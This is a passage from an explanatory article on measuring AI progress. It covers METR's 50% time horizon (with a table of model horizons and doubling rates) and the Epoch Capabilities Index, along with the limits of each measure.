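where t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026. If k were 1, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes, and on only 20% of those that take about 21 hours. A horizon of 320 minutes therefore doesn't mean that a model can do five hours of work reliably. Nor is it the time the model itself takes.

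| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

In that edition, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough, so the time horizon, like a benchmark, can run out of suitable tasks.

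METR's measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, doesn't use a human score as an endpoint, so it can show improvement whether or not the model has passed any human. Task length is also easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. But most of METR's tasks are in software and have results that a program can check. The trend therefore provides little evidence about how quickly models are improving at jobs with vaguer goals, and none about physical chores such as laundry.

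### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. It works much like an Elo rating, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model at 140 should score about 27%, and one at 160 about 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the benchmarks they did take. When an old benchmark saturates, harder ones still separate the best models.

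The index can also show how long a model stays ahead. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. A list of the dates when machines first matched people would not show that leads have become shorter.

Like an Elo rating, the index has no natural zero, and it doesn't show where people would fall on the scale. It also reduces a model's skills to one number, which works best when those skills improve together. A developer could raise a model's index by improving only its mathematics and programming, while the model still misread a third of the clocks on ClockBench.
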